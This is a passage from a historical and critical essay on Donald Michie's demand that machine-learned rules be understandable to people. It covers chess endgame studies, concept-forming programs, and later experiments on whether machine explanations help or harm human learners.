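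Michie extended the lesson to software in general. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, a report to the US Army, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) wanted programs to store knowledge in forms that both computers and human brains could interpret. They called this the "principle of symmetry" and credited it to the computer scientist Marek Sergot. They considered it dangerous to automate "socially critical functions" such as air traffic control and nuclear accident warning without following this principle.

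Michie had been making the case to wider audiences for years. He and Danny Kopec wrote a study for the European Commission on mismatches between how machines represent a problem and how people think about it. He also wrote *The Creative Computer* (1984) with Rory Johnston for general readers.

Michie also had large hopes for machines that people could understand. He and Hayes-Michie thought the world's databases held more potential knowledge than all its experts did, but that people could extract it only as weak statistical correlations. They believed programs that turned the data into readable rules could teach specialists things no specialist had known. They had in mind planning routes, interpreting many signals at once and controlling complicated industrial processes. In a 1984 talk to the Science and Religion Forum in Canterbury, Michie said such rules would be worth having even if nobody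 ran them on a computer, because experts welcomed them as reference material.

### Endings that defeated the experts

Michie's laboratory needed a subject that no expert had mastered, and found one in the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight. Textbooks since 1851 had taught that the side with the knight could usually draw by reaching a certain fortress in a corner. In 1983 another of Thompson's tables showed that the side with the bishops wins from almost every position, though it may need 66 moves.

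John Roycroft, who edited a magazine on chess endings, agreed to study it. He was an unusually good subject because he had played king and rook against king and knight without a mistake in an earlier test. His paper *Expert Against Oracle*, which Michie and Hayes-Michie attached to their report, describes what he did. He began in October 1984 with the published books and twelve sample wins from Thompson's table, but could not consult the table. He recorded his thoughts in a log of more than 200 pages and declared himself ready in January 1985.

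That spring Roycroft played the bishops from ten positions, against defending moves taken from the table. He won eight and gave up the other two after about 70 moves each. Perfect play would have needed only 38% as many moves as he used. Michie and Hayes-Michie called this partial mastery, which seems fair for a test of one man.

According to the log, Roycroft found that familiar principles, such as controlling the centre, helped little or not at all, so he made up new ones. One was to count how many knight's moves separated the defender from the fortress. He also divided the longest wins into five phases, the fourth of which lasted more than twenty moves and had at times an "excruciating slowness and mystery". An expert with some examples to study could evidently invent useful concepts for an ending that had none, but those concepts didn't cover the whole ending.

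The laboratory then moved on to king and queen against king and two bishops, which it expected to be even harder to understand. The two tables are almost exactly the same size, at about 121 million positions each, so size cannot explain the difference. Roycroft sent thirteen chess masters a winning line of 71 moves, the longest in the table, and asked them to describe the main features of the play. Michie and Hayes-Michie call all thirteen "Grandmasters", but only four have that title in their own list, among them John Nunn and Jan Timman.

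Three masters replied and ten did not. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the ten had apparently been "awed by the complexity of the problem". They may have been, but people leave long unpaid questionnaires unanswered for many reasons, so their failure to reply shows very little about chess.

The masters' replies, which the report prints without names, are better evidence. One master found no distinct phases. Another found three, lasting 10, 33 and 28 moves, and compared the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen. The remaining master found four, with breaks after moves 5, 24 and 60, none of which matches a break in the three-phase account. They disagreed even though Roycroft had enclosed his five phases of the bishops-and-knight ending as a model, which must have encouraged them to look for phases.

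The master who had identified four phases doubted his own work. He recognised every manoeuvre in the line but could see no rule for when to use each one, and suspected that none existed. "We 'invent' phases and short manoeuvres," he wrote, "but are they really there?" He also thought this might not matter much, because a player needs only an organised way of winning, not the shortest one. The computer had already shown something valuable, that the queen wins unless the bishops reach a particular defensive position known since the 1760s.

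### Programs that form new concepts

Michie wanted programs to find the concepts when experts could not supply them. Structured induction had made large rules readable, but a person first had to divide the problem into parts. Stephen Muggleton's programs Duce and CIGOL automated some of that work.

Duce starts with a large collection of detailed rules and searches for ways to rewrite them with fewer symbols. Suppose two rules for a robot handling toy blocks both contain the conditions "B is on A" and "C is on B". Duce can replace these conditions in both rules with a single new term and add a rule that defines it. It displays the definition and prompts the user for a name. In Muggleton's example, the user types "stack". The user can reject a term that makes no sense to them.

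The saving depends on how many rules use a term. If we count the symbols on both sides of every rule, defining "stack" adds three symbols and shortens each rule that uses it by one. The whole set of rules grows by one symbol if two rules use the term, but shrinks by one if four do and by thirty-seven if forty do. At each step Duce looks for the rewriting that shortens the set most. Michie's group hoped that terms which shortened many rules would often be meaningful to people.

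CIGOL ("logic" spelled backwards) extended the method to relations between things. It reversed the basic step of deduction, which ordinary logic programs use to draw particular conclusions from general rules. Michie and Hayes-Michie chose an easy problem to test it on, which was to identify the illegal positions in king and rook against king with White to move. The three pieces can be placed in 64³, or 262,144, ways, and about a third of these are illegal, some because the kings stand next to each other.

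The user entered an illegal position with the white king on c4, the black king on d5 and the rook on h1, then another with both kings one square up the board. CIGOL first generalised that every position with the kings on those two files and the rook on h1 was illegal, which the user rejected. It then created a relation, labelled p39, that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, and the user named it "adjacent" when prompted.

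The program came up with the idea of adjacent ranks itself. This was a real advance on ID3, which can only choose among attributes that people have listed. Still, the new rule covered only two pairs of ranks, one pair of files and a single square for the rook. The program also depended heavily on the human judge. When the group ran versions that accepted all their own suggestions, wrong generalisations usually got into the rules.

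A harder problem arises in the endings for which Michie wanted these programs. The user could name p39 immediately because every chess player already has the idea of adjacency. For queen against two bishops, a database could be used to check whether a new term gave correct results, but not whether it meant anything to a player. If the masters have no suitable concept, they may reject a good one because it looks strange. Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted such programs eventually to teach the experts, but the experiment with legal positions came nowhere near testing that.

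### Machines that explain too well

Michie believed that induced rules could already go beyond what experts could say. He called this superarticulacy and made it the subject of a Royal Society lecture, published in 1986. A program infers rules from an expert's recorded decisions, then uses them to justify new decisions more fully and coherently than the expert can.

His main example was KARDIO, a system for diagnosing heart conditions from electrocardiograms, which Ivan Bratko and his colleagues described in a 1989 book. In his comment on Lam's article, Michie said KARDIO had given cardiology its first "certifiably complete, correct, and fully articulate" body of skill in reading electrocardiograms. Doctors had always relied on trained intuition for much of this reading.

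Michie thought a machine could fail Alan Turing's test, in which an examiner exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, by explaining too much. An examiner would soon recognise KARDIO as the machine, he wrote, because no human specialist could explain so much. Thompson's program would have failed for the opposite reason. Turing's own sample questions included a simple chess ending, and Thompson's methods could have produced a perfect move for it but no explanation of why the move was good. Van Emden and Vellino suggest that Michie had in effect replaced Turing's question, whether a machine can think as people do, with the question of whether people can understand what it does.

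But KARDIO fits Michie's own definition poorly. Its rules came from a logical model of the heart, so it had not learned a skill from cardiologists' decisions. The rules must also be "complete" and "correct" only relative to that model. KARDIO does show that a computer can spell out knowledge that specialists usually leave to intuition, but the soybean rules and Shapiro's chess rules are closer to what Michie meant.

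He also hoped that psychologists would use induced rules as "X-ray photos" of skills such as flying a helicopter. The comparison is overstated. Rules that reproduce a pilot's decisions explain the behaviour of a program that follows them, but the pilot's brain may reach the same decisions in some other way.

### The case for machines nobody understands

An engineer could object to Michie that nobody has to understand one of Thompson's tables to find out whether it is right, because a second team can compute the same ending independently and compare the results. For two bishops against knight, another researcher found wins of 67 moves, one more than Thompson's maximum. Further checking showed that these wins were faulty, and Thompson's figure stood. Michie and Hayes-Michie themselves wrote that they knew of no other way to validate such a table, and they planned to build their own for queen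 against two bishops.

The Hoogovens case comes closest to a reply from Michie. A computer can check every position in a chess ending, but a steel mill or crowded airspace has no fixed list of situations to check, so somebody has to watch for cases that nobody tested. This is a good reason to distrust test results from a limited set of cases, but a weaker reason to prefer readable rules, since the people who read them may overlook the same unforeseen case.

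The master's suspicion that the queen's manoeuvres followed no pattern raised a deeper problem, which is that perfect play may have no description both short enough to remember and quick enough to use. The rules of chess and an instruction to search make a short description, but a person could not search fast enough to use it. Michie allowed for this problem. According to van Emden and Vellino, he thought the first job in any field was to find out whether it had a human window. But the principle of symmetry gives no guidance for a field without one. An air traffic authority would then have to choose between a safer program that its controllers could not follow and a worse one that they could, and the 1988 report does not discuss that choice.

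Michie could answer people who expected readable rules to be less accurate by pointing to the soybean rules and Shapiro's structured chess rules, which were both readable and highly accurate. These results show that readable rules are not always less accurate, but they come from tasks for which a readable and accurate rule turned out to exist.

Despite his warnings, Michie conceded in the Canterbury talk that a program which makes good decisions but can't explain them may be "of great value", though he said it isn't an expert system. That distinction doesn't settle whether a hospital or a power station should install such a program, or how much accuracy it should give up for one that its staff can follow.

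## Whether machines can teach people what they have learned

To decide how much accuracy to give up for understanding, people need a way to measure understanding. Michie proposed one in 1988 at the third European Working Session on Learning, a conference at the Turing Institute. His paper, *Machine Learning in the Next Five Years*, set three standards for a learning program. A program meets the weak standard if its predictions improve as it receives more data. It meets the strong standard if it also states what it has learned in symbols, for example as rules. It meets the ultra-strong standard if it teaches people what it has learned and they then do better than people who have studied only the data.

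Quinlan's 177-node tree baffled chess masters, but it met the strong standard because it consisted of explicit questions. Under the ultra-strong standard, researchers can test whether such a tree teaches people instead of arguing about whether it looks readable. They can give the tree to some players and the example positions to others, then test both groups on new positions. The second group is needed because people also learn from examples, so the program could otherwise get credit for what players would have worked out on their own.

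Most researchers settled for the weak standard. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) explains that definitions of machine learning in the 1990s tended to keep only accuracy because, unlike comprehensibility, it was easy to measure. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts even AlphaGo, which beat the strongest human players at the board game Go, in the weak class.

### Turning understanding into a score

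Muggleton, who had written Duce and CIGOL, returned to Michie's standard about thirty years later. He and his colleagues based their measure on school reading tests, in which a pupil reads a passage and answers questions about it. They define a rule's comprehensibility for a group of people as how accurately, on average, the group can use the rule to classify new cases after studying it briefly and without seeing it again. The same rule might therefore score high with chemists and low with everyone else.

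The definition covers how well people apply a rule but not whether they know why it works. Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020) point out in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* that an expert may understand what a model says and how to use it, yet see no reason in medicine or engineering why it should be true. Such a model could still score perfectly under the definition. This is a serious gap for Michie's purposes, because the Hoogovens operators needed to know when the computer's rules would stop working.

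Muggleton and colleagues first gave 78 cognitive science students logical definitions of family relations, some with the familiar names removed. The students answered seven questions about each relation and tried to name it. Those who correctly named "ancestor" averaged 5.75 on its questions, against 3.08 for those who named it wrongly. This somewhat supports Muggleton's earlier practice of asking users to name the terms his programs invented, although good students may simply be better at both tasks.

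The results gave less support to the idea that shorter definitions are clearer. Adding the term "parent" cut the definition of a great-grandparent from eight rules to three, but it helped only in the hardest version of the task, and that improvement was not statistically significant.

The next experiment tested the ultra-strong standard itself. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the definition of a grandparent as a rule about "exothermic" reactions in an invented chemistry. Metagol, a program that learns logical rules, found the rule from examples. The researchers asked 22 students to do the same. Thirteen tried, and one succeeded. The 21 who didn't find the rule averaged 1.76 correct answers out of 7. After seeing Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24 on an equivalent test. A separate group of 21, who saw the rules without doing the exercise first, averaged 4.33, so practice can't explain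 most of the gain.

Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. The effect is large, but part of it may be an artefact of the scoring. Five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing should have earned about 2.5 points. The average of 1.76 suggests that many students declined to guess and that some of the later improvement came from being more willing to answer.

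A larger reservation is that the students, who all had some training in logic, were learning a disguised version of a relation everyone already knows, that of grandparent. This is far from Michie's hope that machines would teach specialists something new.

### Explanations that do harm

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, asked whether a machine's explanation could also leave people worse off. They defined its effect as a difference:

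effect = accuracy after studying the explanation − accuracy after studying examples alone

If the result is negative, the explanation did harm.

The researchers began with noughts and crosses, but most adults already played it well and the explanations made no consistent difference. So they disguised it as the Island Game. Players take turns occupying nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning sets correspond to the lines in noughts and crosses, but the screen looks nothing like the familiar grid.

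A program called MIPlain learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. Its two-move rule is to move so that you have two pairs and your opponent has none. A pair is two places in a winning set with the third still empty. The opponent can block only one pair, so you complete the other. The three-move rule is to create a single pair, let the opponent block it, and then apply the two-move rule.

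Ai and colleagues recruited 90 people online and analysed the results of 58 whose initial scores were neither very high nor very low. All practised on nine positions and saw the correct answers, but half also received explanations of MIPlain's rules in words and pictures. The explanations made no difference to people's play on one-move wins. They improved it on two-move wins (p = 0.028) but made it worse on three-move wins (p = 0.005). A p-value of 0.028 means that a difference at least this large would arise about three times in a hundred if the explanations had no effect.

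To explain this pattern, Ai and colleagues proposed a "cognitive window" with two limits. First, they argued that an explanation cannot help if following it takes as much work as solving the problem without it, which is why one-move wins fall outside the window. They estimated the work of following a rule by counting the symbols a person has to keep in mind at each step.

The other limit concerns the number of possible strategies that a learner would have to search through. In the Island Game, each rule follows one of four templates, and each template has three slots that take one of two basic ideas. There are therefore 4 × 2³, or 32, possible rules. A strategy of *n* rules is one of 32ⁿ possibilities:

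| Rules in the strategy | Possible strategies |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 |
| 4 | about 1 million |
| 7 | about 34 billion |

Ai and colleagues put the limit at two rules for people recruited online and four for a small group of students, but the strategy for three-move wins needs seven.

The harm is better established than this explanation of it. Ai and colleagues estimated the limits from how much of the strategy participants could describe in writing after playing the game, then used those limits to explain results from the same experiment. A better test would estimate the limits from one game and use them to predict which explanations will do harm in another.

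### Teaching the parts first

If a strategy is too large to learn at once, a teacher can break it up. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tried this with novices sorting fruit by weight. Their paper, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, compares the cognitive window to Michie's human window. The participants had a balance that compared two pieces at a time. About half first learned to merge two rows that were already in order, a step in an efficient method called merge sort, and then learned to sort. The rest learned sorting first. About half of each group also received explanations of merging based on machine-learned rules.

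The analysis covered 79 people with middling scores on a reasoning test, out of 124 recruited online. Those who learned merging first were better at sorting (p = 0.001). Timing may partly explain this, because everyone took the sorting test last, and people who had learned sorting first had lessons on merging between their sorting practice and the test. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they could not eliminate such effects.

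The explanations had no significant effect on scores for merging or sorting, but Ai and colleagues write in their abstract that explanations of one task can help people understand the next. They base this on the methods people chose. Among the 20 who learned merging first and received explanations, the number using something like quicksort, another efficient method, rose from 7 in practice to 13 in the test. Those attempts also scored higher than the group's other attempts. This result is worth following up, but Michie's standard requires that the people who were taught do better overall, and here they did not.

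### Lessons written by language models

The game and sorting lessons depended on templates that experts wrote by hand for each subject. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, could write the explanations instead.

The subject was finding a faulty component in an electrical circuit. A program called Hopper learned from examples to choose the test that divides the possible faults most evenly. ID3 uses the same entropy calculation. With eight equally likely faults, a test that separates four from four gives 1 bit of information, while one that separates one from seven gives about 0.54 bits.

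Two coding models, Qwen2.5 Coder 14B and StarCoder V2 15B, described Hopper's rules in plain English. DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned the descriptions into explanations. These two models and o3-mini then scored the explanations higher than the hand-made templates from the earlier studies. The researchers made the final selection themselves, which proved necessary because, for one of the three lessons, other high-scoring explanations ignored the structure of the circuit.

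The trial compared 40 people who learned from examples alone, 62 who also read the models' explanations and 42 who read short explanations by experts. All then took tests on circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. In the analysis they had registered in advance, Ai and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on any of the three tests.

So the experts' explanations did not help people in general either. On circuits, they did help the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, but the models' explanations gave this group no advantage. Ai and colleagues had not planned to divide the participants in these ways, so the finding needs to be tested in a new trial.

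Much stronger models have appeared since, and they may well write better lessons. But Ai and colleagues blame the length and complexity of the models' explanations, and the scoring instructions had asked the judges to consider depth, creativity and level of detail. A stronger model working to the same instructions could produce an even fuller explanation that teaches no better.

People can also prefer more detailed rules. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, collected 2,958 judgments from 390 people online. In the main task, participants saw a shorter and a longer rule and chose the more plausible one. The rules concerned poisonous mushrooms, traffic deaths, film ratings and the quality of life in cities. Participants did not generally prefer shorter rules, and in two of the four topics they preferred longer ones.

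One short rule for classifying mushrooms is that a mushroom is poisonous if it smells foul. A longer rule that covers about as many poisonous mushrooms lists a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruising, a single ring and a silky stalk. The short rule is easier to apply, but Fürnkranz and colleagues thought rules like the long one looked more convincing.

They separated plausibility from comprehensibility. Their participants were not experts and did not have to check or use the rules. The result is therefore compatible with the harm long rules did in the Island Game, since people may like an explanation they cannot use. It also weakens some of Michie's own evidence. Westinghouse's engineers approved the induced rules and Jacobsen adopted the soybean rules for reference, but approval would not have met the standard Michie set in 1988.

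### Discoveries that people may not understand

AI systems now produce scientific and mathematical results that their users did not work out. By Michie's ultra-strong standard, such a system should also be able to teach people what it found. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, expects machines to gradually automate the scientific method itself. He sees integration as the main problem, because machines can already do the separate parts of scientific work. King helped build Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and ran experiments to test them.

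Adam expressed its hypotheses in logic, which people could read. King also lists interpretable conclusions among the themes from DENDRAL that remain central to AI for science. But he does not include teaching in his definition of an AI scientist, and he thinks such machines could study systems too complicated for people to investigate unaided. Explanations of those systems are likely to be long, like the ones that did harm in the Island Game.

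Protein research shows how accurate a program can be without explaining its predictions. In 1990 King and Sternberg published comprehensible rules that a learning program had found for predicting part of a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold 2, a neural network, later greatly improved structure prediction, and its database covers more than 200 million proteins. King points out that such networks often predict accurately without the explicit theories that scientists have traditionally favoured. On its own, a network of this kind meets only Michie's weak standard.

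Mathematics provides the best argument for accepting results that people do not understand. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, so people can be certain of a theorem even if nobody can follow its proof. Thompson's chess tables had a similar advantage. People still have to understand the theorem's formal statement, or they may have a correct proof of the wrong thing. The argument does not apply to yeast genes or proteins because, as King notes, empirical science depends on physical experiments rather than proof.
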